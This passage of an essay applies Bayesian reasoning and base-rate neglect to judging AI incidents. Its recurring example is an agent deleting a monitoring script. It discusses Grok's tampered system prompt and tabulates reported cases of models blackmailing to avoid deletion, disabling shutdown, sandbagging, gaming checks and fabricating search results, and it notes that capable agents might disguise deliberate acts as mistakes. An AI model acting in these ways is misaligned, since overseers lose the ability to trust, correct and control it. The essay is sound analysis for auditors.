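Tao points out a related trick, which is to treat a suspect as brilliant or incompetent depending on what the argument requires. A theory of a scheming agent could make the same mistake if it assumed the agent was cunning enough to leave no other trace of its plans, yet careless enough to delete a script in plain view. Each assumption helps explain one piece of evidence, but an agent that fits both has a lower prior probability than an agent that fits either one.

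Tao later published a worksheet that makes the error easier to catch. The user writes down each hypothesis exactly before entering any probabilities, then uses the same wording for the prior and the likelihood. An auditor who has written "the agent tends to remove scripts it recognises as monitoring" must use the prior odds of that specific hypothesis, 1 to 10,000, rather than the odds of misalignment in general.

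### The trick deck

Tao's cult is absurd, but one can always construct a hypothesis that fits the outcome perfectly. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, quotes the statistician Richard Royall's discussion of an example with playing cards. Someone shuffles a deck and turns over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. This card has a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so the observation favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. A seven of clubs would have favoured a deck of 52 sevens of clubs just as strongly.

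Royall's ranking of the two decks follows from the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood. As *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) quotes it, an observation supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if it is more probable under A than under B, and the ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. For two precise hypotheses, this ratio is the Bayes factor. Likelihoodists hold that statistics should report the ratio and leave out the prior odds.

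It follows, awkwardly for them, that the top card of a normal deck will always be strong evidence for some trick deck. Royall accepted this and thought that people who find it disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) explains that Royall and the statistician A. W. F. Edwards separated the strength of the evidence from how certain one should be and from what one should do. A card player can therefore agree that the ace strongly supports the trick deck over a normal one and still be almost sure that the deck is normal. Likewise, the auditor in the invented case has a Bayes factor of 10,000 but believes the hypothesis only at even odds, and still has to choose between a cheap filter and more expensive protection.

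Mayo does not accept the reply. The trick-deck hypothesis has not passed a severe test in her sense, because it is chosen to match whatever card is drawn, so no card could have counted against it. Her criticism applies to the procedure of choosing the trick deck after the draw. Royall's figure of 52 is still correct for comparing the two decks, and a Bayesian would use it too.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the deck consists of 52 copies of a single card, and that this card is equally likely to be any of the 52. Each possible trick deck then has a prior probability of 1 in 520. Turning over the ace of diamonds multiplies the probability of the ace-of-diamonds deck by 52, from 1 in 520 to 1 in 10, and eliminates the other 51 trick decks. The total probability of a trick deck is still 1 in 10, so the draw is no evidence that the deck is rigged, although it identifies which card a rigged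 deck would have to contain.

The statistician Ryan Giordano takes the objection to the law of likelihood further in *St. Augustine's question* (2022). Augustine believed that God decides even the result of drawing lots. Giordano tosses a fair-looking coin, gets heads, and compares two hypotheses: that heads had a probability of one half, and that God willed heads, which gave it a probability of 1. The law favours God's will by a factor of 2. For the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, the factor is 64. Even the weaker hypothesis that each toss had a 60 per cent chance of landing as it did beats the fair coin by a factor of about 3. Giordano concludes that the law always favours the most deterministic hypothesis available, so it could never lead anyone to believe in chance. Statisticians avoid this only by adding something to the law, such as priors or a penalty for complexity.

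One answer to this kind of objection is to restrict the law. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'* (2015) argues that the law compares only parameter values within a single statistical model, and that some hypotheses do not correspond to any such value. This restriction may exclude divine providence, but it works less well for the trick deck. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that one could list all the possible decks before drawing a card, and a statistician could then build a model that includes them all.

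The law of likelihood is also little help with the question people asked in the Philippines, whether the lottery was rigged in any way. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* reports Royall's view that the law does not in general apply to composite hypotheses, which contain more than one precise hypothesis. Averaging over the variants would require prior weights, which likelihoodists want to avoid. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) proposes an extension, but *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) describes extensions of this kind as controversial. Giving the whole hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting variant would repeat the error Tao describes, because "rigged in some way" would then have the same likelihood as the cult hypothesis.

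### When suspicion is justified

A striking result can still be good reason to change one's beliefs. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) describes a deck that is either normal or made up entirely of aces of spades, with a 10 per cent chance of the latter. Drawing an ace of spades raises that chance to about 85 per cent. The likelihoods are the same as in Royall's example, 1 and 1 in 52, but here the whole 10 per cent belongs to one trick deck, whereas before it was spread over 52.

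*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* compares the two situations. In one, the participant hears about a deck made up of tens of diamonds before drawing the ten of diamonds. In the other, the idea of such a deck comes up only after the draw. The paper finds that the likelihood ratio is the same in both, and that people react differently because of what they expected beforehand.

Suspicion is therefore justified when a cause has a reasonable prior and what we already know about it would single out the outcome, even if nobody named that outcome in advance. Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) with letters lying on a table in the order CONSTANTINOPLE. We conclude that someone arranged them, he wrote, although chance is no less likely to produce this order than any other. If the word did not exist in any language, we would suspect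 nothing.

The 14 letters can be arranged in about 3.6 billion distinct ways. To put invented numbers on Laplace's example, suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 that someone used the letters to spell a word rather than scattering them at random. These letters form hardly any other single word, so the probability of getting CONSTANTINOPLE is close to 1 if someone did, and the posterior odds are about 3.6 million to 1. The order NLOTCAPNISTEON is just as improbable by chance, but nobody who meant to spell a word would have produced it. One could suppose that someone wanted that exact sequence, but this hypothesis would be tailored to the result, like the trick deck.

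In the Philippine draw, only the ticket buyers were known to single out multiples of nine. The pattern is therefore good evidence about how they chose their numbers, but very little evidence about how the machine drew the winning ones.

Tao came to a different conclusion about the official results of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The announced vote totals corresponded almost exactly to percentages with one decimal place, such as 51.2 per cent. According to Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, he put the probability of this happening naturally at 1 in 100 million and considered manipulation a credible explanation. That low probability alone would prove no more than the lottery's 1 in 29 million. But someone who chose the percentages first and then calculated the votes would produce exactly this kind of total, and governments have falsified elections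 often enough to give that explanation a reasonable prior.

A lottery can also be rigged without producing odd-looking numbers. On 29 December 2010 the American game Hot Lotto drew the unremarkable numbers 3, 12, 16, 26 and 33, with 11 as the extra ball. But nobody claimed the jackpot of more than 14 million dollars for almost a year, which troubled the lottery in Iowa, where someone had bought the winning ticket. Hours before the deadline, a New York lawyer presented the ticket on behalf of a trust registered in Belize. He later withdrew the claim when the lottery insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket.

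An ordinary winner has little reason to give up a fortune to stay anonymous, but someone barred from playing has a strong one. Investigators released security footage of the purchase in 2014, and colleagues recognised Eddie Tipton, the head of information security at the association that ran the draw. In 2017 Tipton admitted installing code that made the association's number generators predictable on certain dates.

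By then, investigators had recovered a copy of this code from a computer used in a 2007 Wisconsin draw. When they ran it with the date of that draw, it reproduced the winning numbers. The fit was close to perfect, as with Tao's cult, but here the investigators had not chosen the hypothesis to match the numbers. The code was already on the machine and would have produced the same numbers whatever anyone suspected.

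### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People had to judge this strange behaviour before they knew its cause. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

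Tampering was already a serious hypothesis before the announcement, partly because it had a reasonable prior. A system prompt is text that an employee with access can edit in minutes, without retraining the model. Tampering had also happened before. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval.

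The likelihood was high too. Grok's irrelevant remarks began suddenly and kept returning to one subject in unrelated conversations, as they would if every conversation contained the same instruction. If Grok had merely misunderstood each post, the remarks should have been about many different things. But a technical fault that inserted the same stray text everywhere would have had the same effect as an instruction, so the repetition pointed to a shared cause without showing that anyone had intended it.

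The topic helped to separate these two. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had repeatedly claimed that white farmers there were victims of persecution, and the subject was politically contentious. A person who wanted to influence Grok's political answers might well have chosen it. If, to use invented figures, such a person would choose this topic 1 time in 20 and a fault would produce it 1 time in 1,000, the topic alone favours tampering by a factor of 50. But the first white South Africans to enter the United States under a new refugee programme had arrived two days earlier, and their arrival was widely reported. If a fault tended to produce topics in the news and would have produced this one 1 time in 50, the factor falls to 2.5.

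The broad and narrow versions of the hypothesis are easy to mix up here too. Developers change system prompts all the time, usually with permission and for routine reasons, so "someone changed the prompt" has a very high prior. But only a change aimed at a political topic would make remarks about South Africa likely, and such changes are much rarer. The February incident mattered because it raised the prior of politically motivated changes in particular.

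Some of Grok's replies stated that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. This was weak evidence because a chatbot can make up an account of its own instructions, but it was stronger than an outsider's guess because the system prompt is part of the model's input. xAI then confirmed that a change to the prompt was the cause. Only xAI's statement supports the claim that the change was unauthorised, and the company did not name the person responsible.

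Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had tried Grok while the replies were still appearing. She told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have programmed the response about South Africa deliberately and then made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. Such a mistake would explain why Grok gave that response to people who had asked about baseball.

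## Base rates and how they are neglected

People who suspected tampering with Grok could point to an earlier case of it. Priors often come from records like this, which provide a base rate. But people who know a base rate often ignore it or give it far too little weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) call both errors neglect in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*.

In the hypothetical coding agent example, an auditor who looked only at the Bayes factor would put the odds that the agent meant to escape monitoring at 10,000 to 1, when the correct odds are 1 to 1.

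### The taxicab problem

In the standard example, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness identifies the cab as blue. When the court tests him in similar conditions, he names each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

If both colours are equally prone to accidents, the prior odds of blue against green are 15 to 85. The witness says "blue" with a probability of 0.8 if the cab was blue and 0.2 if it was green, so the Bayes factor is 4. The posterior odds are

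15/85 × 0.8/0.2 = 12/17

which is a probability of 12/29, or about 41 per cent. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 blue cabs as blue, but would also report 17 of the 85 green cabs as blue. Most reports of a blue cab would therefore be wrong.

People typically answer 80 per cent because they confuse the probability that the witness says "blue" when the cab is blue with the probability that the cab is blue when the witness says so. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave 52 people a version with the colours swapped. 36 per cent of them answered 80 per cent, and only about 10 per cent gave an answer close to the correct 41 per cent.

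Doctors make the same error. Tversky and Kahneman describe a question that other researchers put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it is positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false alarms and one real case, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and almost half said 95 per cent. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a similar result for breast cancer screening, where 79 per cent of 160 gynaecologists gave a wrong answer.

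### When people do use base rates

When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out of the cab problem, almost everyone correctly answered 15 per cent. People therefore understand what a base rate is, but ignore it once they have more specific evidence. Bar-Hillel argues that they ignore it because it seems irrelevant to them. In an earlier experiment by Lyon and Slovic, participants chose between three arguments: that only the proportion of cabs mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument was one of the options.

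Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank therefore describe the main question as when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do. People neglect base rates less when these have a causal connection to the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman changed the cab problem so that the two companies were equally large but green cabs had 85 per cent of the accidents. The correct answer was still 41 per cent, but the median answer fell from 80 to 60 per cent, presumably because people now pictured reckless green drivers. People also neglect base rates less when the evidence about the case is vaguer. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, as 80 per cent of one company's cabs and 20 per cent of the other's did, the median answer was 48 per cent.

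A base rate can also describe a situation, and people tend to miss this when they judge character. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a study by Nisbett and Borgida in which participants watched a short interview with someone from an earlier experiment and predicted whether that person had helped a stranger in distress. Being told that few people in the experiment had helped did not affect their predictions. They seem to have concluded that the earlier group was unusually callous, when in fact the situation discouraged helping. An auditor could make the same error about an agent. If nearly every agent given the same task deletes the recording script, the cause probably lies in the task, and the deletion reveals little about this agent.

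Stating the numbers as counts makes the calculation easier. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give a problem about heroin addiction in both forms. In probabilities, 0.01 per cent of a population is addicted, and fresh needle marks are found on every addict and on 0.19 per cent of everyone else. In counts, 10 people out of 100,000 are addicted, and the marks are found on all 10 and on 190 of the other 99,990. The counts make it much easier to see that only 10 of the 200 people with marks are addicts. The earlier count of 100,010 agents simplified the deleted-script example in the same way.

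Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that about 4 per cent of people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when given probabilities and about 24 per cent when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities, the format in which they had learned statistics at school. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Training and diagrams also help, and according to Fenwick and colleagues they help with either format.

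Experience alone corrects base-rate neglect slowly. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave participants a problem with the same figures as the cab problem 200 times and showed them the true outcome after each round. Their average answer fell only from 64 to 54 per cent. Participants who never saw the 15 and 80 per cent figures, and had to learn from the outcomes alone, did better and ended at 46. Misplaced confidence was part of the reason, since the final average was 43 when the researchers told people after the first round that their answer was wrong. Showing participants a running summary of the outcomes brought it to 44. People who investigate AI incidents rarely learn the true cause so quickly, which gives them even less chance to correct themselves.

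### Sally Clark

People most easily overlook how rare one explanation is when the other is rare too. Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost an infant son in 1996 and another about a year later. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The prosecution relied mainly on medical evidence, but the paediatrician Roy Meadow also testified about the chance of two cot deaths, meaning sudden infant deaths that remain unexplained after a full investigation.

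According to Sesardic's *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), Meadow took his figure from a study that put the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for well-off, non-smoking families with a mother over 26, like the Clarks. He squared this probability to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths.

Squaring the probability of one cot death is valid only if a first death in a family does not make a second more likely. The Royal Statistical Society objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well make a second more likely. Plus Magazine's *Beyond reasonable doubt* notes that Meadow's figure implied one double cot death per century in England and Wales, whereas a better estimate was about five a year. Sesardic replies that many specialists did consider the deaths independent, and that parents who have lost one baby take extra care of the next. He doubts that a first cot death makes a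 second more than four times as likely, and a fourfold increase would change the figure only to about 1 in 18 million.

Even a correct figure could not have shown on its own whether Clark was guilty. Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* reports mathematician Ray Hill's argument that the jurors probably took 1 in 73 million to be the chance that Clark was innocent, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Two babies had died, and the jury had to choose between two explanations that were both extremely improbable beforehand. NRICH's *Probability in Court* puts the probability of a double murder at 1 in 2 billion. Among 2 billion families, about 27 would lose two babies to cot death even on Meadow's figure, and one would lose two to murder, so the odds before the medical evidence would be about 27 to 1 in favour of innocence.

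Hill estimated that 1 infant in 1,300 dies of cot death and 1 in 21,700 is a victim of homicide, which makes cot death about 17 times as likely, according to Cosmos. For two deaths in one family, he estimated that two cot deaths are about 9 times as likely as two murders. The ratio is lower because a first murder raises the risk of a second murder more than a first cot death raises the risk of a second cot death.

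The choice of rival hypothesis also matters. Clark would have been a murderer if she had killed only one of her sons, so innocence should be compared with at least one murder rather than with a double murder. Under one probability expert's assumptions, the prior odds favour innocence by 30 to 1 over a double murder but by only 5 to 2 over at least one murder. If the medical evidence is five times more probable given guilt, the odds become 6 to 1 for innocence in the first comparison and 2 to 1 for guilt in the second. Odds of 2 to 1 are still far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because test results on bacteria had not been presented at the trial.

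Sesardic also points out that the records behind a base rate can be wrong. Deaths are labelled "cot death" when nobody can explain them, so some may be homicides. If every label is correct, a single cot death is 16.4 times as likely as a homicide on his figures. If 10 per cent of recorded cot deaths were really homicides, the ratio falls to 5.6, and if 20 per cent were, it falls to 3.1. The ratio falls this sharply because recorded cot deaths far outnumber homicides, so reclassifying even a small share of them multiplies the number of homicides.

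### A prior that nothing can move

An investigator who respects base rates can go too far and give an unlikely hypothesis a prior probability of zero. No Bayes factor can then raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the rule against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

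Evidence can, however, overcome an extremely low prior. Suppose a sceptic in the invented case gives the script-removing disposition prior odds of 1 to a trillion. After one deletion, the odds are 1 to 100 million. If the same agent deleted the script in three runs with independent errors, the odds would be even.

Few people would set a prior of zero, but they can get the same result by adjusting the likelihoods. After the first deletion, the sceptic might say that agents delete files by mistake all the time, and so raise the likelihood under the mistake hypothesis from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The Bayes factor is then 1, and if the sceptic does this after each deletion, even a thousand deletions won't change the odds. Raising the likelihood would be reasonable if someone had measured how often agents make this mistake, but raising it only because the deletion happened assumes the conclusion.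 A sceptic can guard against this by writing down, before any incident, what an agent would have to do to make the odds even.

### Why strong evidence is common

People overcome low prior odds every day without an extraordinary investigation. Mark Xu made this point in a 2021 essay, *Strong Evidence is Common*, using the example of learning someone's name. If 1 stranger in a million is called Eleanor Whitcombe, and a woman on a train opens a passport with that name in it, hardly anyone would doubt that this is her name.

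Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 passport in 1,000 carries a false name, and that any given name is as common among false names as among real ones. If the woman has another name, the probability that her passport reads "Eleanor Whitcombe" is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in a billion. If it is her name, the probability is close to 1. The Bayes factor is about a billion, so the odds go from a million to 1 against the name to 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

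The passport is strong evidence because it would almost never show this particular name if the holder's real name were different. Passports are usually right, and the few errors are spread over a million names. The witness to the hit-and-run provided much weaker evidence because there were only two possible colours, so whenever he was wrong he named the other one. If every forger used the name Eleanor Whitcombe, the Bayes factor would drop to about 1,000, and the odds would be 1,000 to 1 that the passport was false.

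Similarly, the deletion in the invented case is strong evidence because a confused agent could have done thousands of other things. But some AI errors do cluster around the behaviour that investigators fear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular misaligned action and deliberately took that action. If many models do this, a dramatic act in a test is only weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

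### Where a base rate for motives could come from

Motives are harder to count than cabs, because someone must first establish the motive in each case, and the motive is what is in doubt. A researcher must also choose a reference class, the set of cases in which to count. The deletion could be counted among all runs by coding agents, the runs of this one model, or the incidents that have alarmed an auditor, and each class may have a different base rate.

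Both hypotheses need base rates from the same reference class, whichever class one chooses. Sesardic points out that the 1 in 8,543 figure for cot death came from well-off, non-smoking families, while Hill's 1 in 21,700 for homicide came from the whole population. Comparing these mismatched figures makes cot death seem only 2.5 times as likely as homicide, instead of 17 times.

Taking the base rate from a class of alarming incidents also risks counting the evidence twice, because the evidence is already used to define the class. In the invented case, about 1 agent in 10,000 has the disposition, but half of the agents that delete the script have it. An auditor who learned from past investigations that half of such deletions were deliberate would already have the posterior odds. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor of 10,000 would count the deletion again.

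Researchers can also measure how often models misbehave in tests, but the result depends on how they score the responses. *Position* examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. The share of the same responses that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the AI judge and cut-off. *Position* also tested a model trained on unpopular but harmless opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88 per cent of that model's coherent responses counted as misaligned. A base rate of a few per cent from such a test could therefore come mostly from the method.

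### The ten cases as a sample

Investigations of real behaviour seem a better source. The table summarises the ten concerning behaviours and their benign explanations listed in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

| Model | Behaviour | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Invented search results after receiving false, defamatory material about Anthropic | Took the material for an attempt to hijack it |
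| Claude 4.5 family | Refused to help with some safety research | May have taken the requests for attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Used aggressive methods that the user would not endorse | Was overzealous about finishing the task |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmailed people when it faced deletion | The prompt told it to consider threats to its goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Took undesirable actions in tests | Often saw the test as a puzzle or a harmless simulation |
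| Models not named | Disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems | Did not know which instruction came first |
| Gemini models | Took the misaligned action that a test was looking for | Recognised the test and acted accordingly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke an instruction to use only one tool | The instructions did not cover what to do if the tool failed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Wrote the answers to a practice set into a prompt it was meant to improve | Used poor judgement |
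| DeepSeek R1 | Underperformed on a maths test | Often read a warning about high scores as an instruction to do badly |

The essay counts none of its ten cases as misalignment, but they cannot show how rare misalignment is, because only cases with benign explanations were included. The essay also says that closer study has largely produced benign explanations across the literature. That would be more useful evidence, but the essay does not count how many investigations ended otherwise.

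One case from the same research group fits less well. Kimi K2 Thinking worked around a required check in a coding task to avoid the effort of fixing the errors. The investigators concluded that it did so intentionally, though they found no substantial evidence that it knew its developer would disapprove. This investigation is in the essay's appendix and is not among the ten.

Even a fair sample of ten would leave the base rate very uncertain. If misalignment caused a quarter of all such incidents, ten picked at random would still all be benign about 1 time in 18. The ten are also less varied than they look. Four concern Claude models, at least three concern Gemini, and no OpenAI model is named as the one that misbehaved. Three of the explanations come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. An AI company has the best access to its models, but also a commercial interest in a harmless explanation.

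Most of the behaviours occurred in artificial tests, whereas the agent in the invented case was doing an ordinary job. A model that is speeding up a developer's tests has less reason to think it is in a puzzle or a simulation, so one common kind of benign explanation is less likely to apply. But many artificial tests are designed to tempt a model to misbehave, which is not usually true of an ordinary job.

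Some of the ten are hard to call mistakes, because the model may have realised what it was doing. DeepSeek R1 did make a mistake if it thought it had been told to do badly. But Claude Mythos Preview acted out of zeal despite the risk, and if it knew that the user would object, its behaviour was misalignment. The Gemini models that recognised a test took the misaligned action on purpose, though they may have believed that nothing real was at stake. Reclassifying only the Claude and Gemini cases would raise the count of misalignment from none in ten to two in ten.

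Other explanations are incomplete. Removing the line about goals from Claude Opus 4.1's prompt cut the rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent. The line clearly encouraged blackmail, but it cannot explain the blackmail that still occurred without it. Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying answers into its prompt when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The essay's explanation is that the model had judged badly before, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to keep a record.

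"Benign" is therefore a broader category than "mistake". It covers any behaviour whose cause investigators found to be less worrying than they first suspected. If an agent deletes the recording script to save time, knowing that its user would object, the deletion could count as benign even though it is misaligned in the sense that matters to the auditor.

### Sceptical priors and newer models

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* bases its case for sceptical priors on the record of benign explanations and on sensational reporting, which makes later warnings less credible. The first reason is evidence about AI systems, whereas the second is a prediction about how people will react and would hold even if misalignment were common. The essay concludes that proving a real case will require a substantial body of evidence, and it recommends more research on how to gather it.

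*Position* gives the first reason some support. It finds that studies of deception often fail to rule out role-play, and studies of resistance to shutdown often fail to rule out unclear instructions. It says the studies' findings justify more cautious conclusions than readers often draw, but does not dismiss them. Its main example of unclear instructions is also the shutdown case in the table, so the two works partly rely on the same investigation.

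This record may be a poor guide to more capable models. Many of the ten explanations involve confusion, such as a model misreading a document or being unable to tell which instruction came first. If better models are confused less often, such behaviour becomes less likely under the mistake hypothesis. Suppose, in the invented case, that a newer agent deletes the script by mistake in 1 run in a million instead of 1 in 100,000. With the same prior odds, the posterior odds in favour of the disposition rise from 1:1 to 10:1.

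A more capable misaligned agent would also be less likely to delete a script in plain view if, as the essay predicts, it acts where its behaviour could pass for a mistake. If the newer agent with the disposition deleted the script in 1 run in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the odds in the example would be even again.

Records could also understate the base rate of misalignment if some deliberate acts pass as mistakes, just as cot death statistics are distorted when homicides go undetected. Suppose investigators have classified 990 incidents as mistakes and 10 as misalignment. If 1 per cent of the apparent mistakes were really deliberate, the true number of misaligned cases would be about 20, twice the recorded figure. As models get better at making deliberate acts look like mistakes, a clean record becomes weaker evidence against misalignment.

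Models' motives may also be changing. According to the essay, recent models have motives robust enough for researchers to study, such as seeking reward, wanting to appear successful and avoiding work, and such research might not have been feasible a year earlier. None of these motives amounts to a plan to escape oversight, but they make it less safe to assume that any harmful act by a newer model must be due to confusion.

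None of this shows that misalignment is common in newer models. People can also overuse the argument, since every new model differs from earlier ones in some way. If each release counted as its own class, the behaviour of earlier models, good or bad, would not be evidence about how a new one will behave.

An auditor who cannot decide which class applies can average over them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent resembles older models, of which 1 in 10,000 has the script-removing disposition, and a 10 per cent chance that it belongs to a new class in which 1 in 100 does. The prior probability is

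0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 917. If the likelihoods are the same in both classes, the deletion raises the odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of the disposition, compared with even odds if the agent certainly belonged to the older class. More than nine tenths of the prior comes from the class that the auditor thought unlikely to apply. Counting past incidents more precisely would hardly affect the result, whereas evidence about which class the agent belongs to could change it a great deal.

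## How the incident came to be noticed

The calculations so far assume that the auditor picked the run before it began. Usually, though, strange behaviour is noticed because someone searches a large number of runs for anything alarming, or because one user out of millions posts a log online. The evidence is then that people who looked in a particular way found a deletion and reported it. The probability of that depends on how many runs there were and how people searched them.

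Suppose the developer in the invented case has run the same agent a million times, and a search for anything alarming finds at least one run in which it deleted the recording script. If only mistakes can cause a deletion, they cause 10 on average, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

An agent with the disposition is practically certain to delete the script at least once in a million runs. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1.00005, and the odds stay at about 1 to 10,000. If the same log had come from a run picked at random, the odds would have risen to even.

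The table shows how the odds change with the size of the search if the auditor learns only that at least one deletion occurred. All its figures are invented.

| Runs searched | Chance of at least one deletion if only mistakes cause it | Chance if the agent has the disposition | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | Almost 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
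| 10,000 | 0.095 | Almost 1 | 10.5 | 1 to 950 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | Almost 1 | 1.6 | 1 to 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99995 | Almost 1 | 1.00005 | 1 to 10,000 |

The search makes this difference because every run comes from one agent, which either has the disposition or lacks it. If a million separately trained agents had each done one run, the odds for any agent caught deleting the script would still be even, as in the earlier count of 100,010 agents. But companies usually run many copies of a single model, and the copies share its dispositions.

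### The woman who won the lottery twice

A woman in New Jersey won the state lottery twice within four months, and a front-page story in the New York Times gave the odds as 1 in 17 trillion. In a 1989 paper on coincidences, which Singal (2004) quotes in *Coincidences*, the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called this figure the right answer to "a not very relevant question". The figure is the chance that someone who buys one ticket in each of two New Jersey lotteries wins both. The woman had bought many tickets, and so had millions of other people, any of whom would have made the news by winning twice.

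Two statisticians at Purdue University, Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States was better than 1 in 30 over four months and better than even over seven years. The four-month figure is more than 500 billion times the newspaper's.

Diaconis and Mosteller explain such cases with their "law of truly large numbers", which holds that even a bizarre coincidence will probably occur somewhere given enough opportunities. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will have 250 a day and nearly 100,000 a year. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood had considered a one-in-a-million event surprising, according to MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*.

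The size of the sample depends on how the person asking learned of the incident. When Israel's national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a month, the statistician Isaac Meilijson put the chance at once in 10,000 years. That may be right for one lottery, but with around 100 large lotteries in the world, such a repeat should happen somewhere about once a century. Similarly, an auditor who has searched one company's logs should count that company's runs. Someone who learns of a deletion from the news should count every run, at any company, that would have made the news if it had led to a similar deletion.

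Diaconis and Mosteller also warn that coincidences seem rarer than they are because people count near matches as if they were exact ones. A search for "anything alarming" has the same effect, since it would have flagged many behaviours besides the deletion. Suppose there are 1,000 such behaviours, and each happens by mistake in 1 run in 100,000. About 1 run in 100 then contains something alarming, and a search of 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such run.

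### What the count adds

A search provides much better evidence if it includes a count of the deletions found. An agent with the disposition should delete the script in about 100,000 of its million runs, whereas mistakes should account for about 10. If a thorough search finds exactly 10, that rules out this disposition, under which the probability of such a count is less than 10^-45,000. Finding 100,000 would rule out mistakes at the assumed rate just as firmly.

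It also matters how long the search took. Suppose the auditor reads the logs in order and stops at the first deletion. If that is in the fifth run, the Bayes factor is

(0.9^4 × 0.1) / 0.00001 ≈ 6,600

or nearly as much as for a single run picked in advance. (The four clean runs before it hardly affect the likelihood of a mistake.) If the first deletion is in the hundredth run, the Bayes factor is only about 0.3, so the find counts slightly against the disposition. An agent with the disposition would almost certainly have deleted the script sooner. In the table, a search of 100 runs gave a factor of 1,000 in favour of the disposition, because there the auditor did not know that 99 of the runs were clean.

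Someone who still suspects the agent after a count of 10 might suppose that it has the disposition but seldom acts on it. If the disposition causes a deletion in 1 run in 100,000, on top of those caused by mistakes, the expected count is 20. A count of 10 is then about 20 times less probable than if the agent only makes mistakes.

Weakening the disposition also removes most of the support for the suspicion, which was serious only because the original disposition made the deletion so much more likely. In a run picked at random, an agent with the weaker disposition deletes the script with a probability of 2 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for an agent without it. The Bayes factor therefore falls from 10,000 to 2, and the odds fall from even to 1:5,000.

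A higher count would support the hypothesis of a rare disposition. If the search finds 30 deletions where mistakes should have caused 10, a disposition that adds 20 makes this count about 424,000 times more probable than mistakes alone would. But nobody would have singled out a rate of 20 in a million beforehand, so most of the prior probability for rare dispositions belongs to other rates. The assumed rate of mistakes may also be wrong, and if it is 30 in a million, mistakes explain the count just as well.

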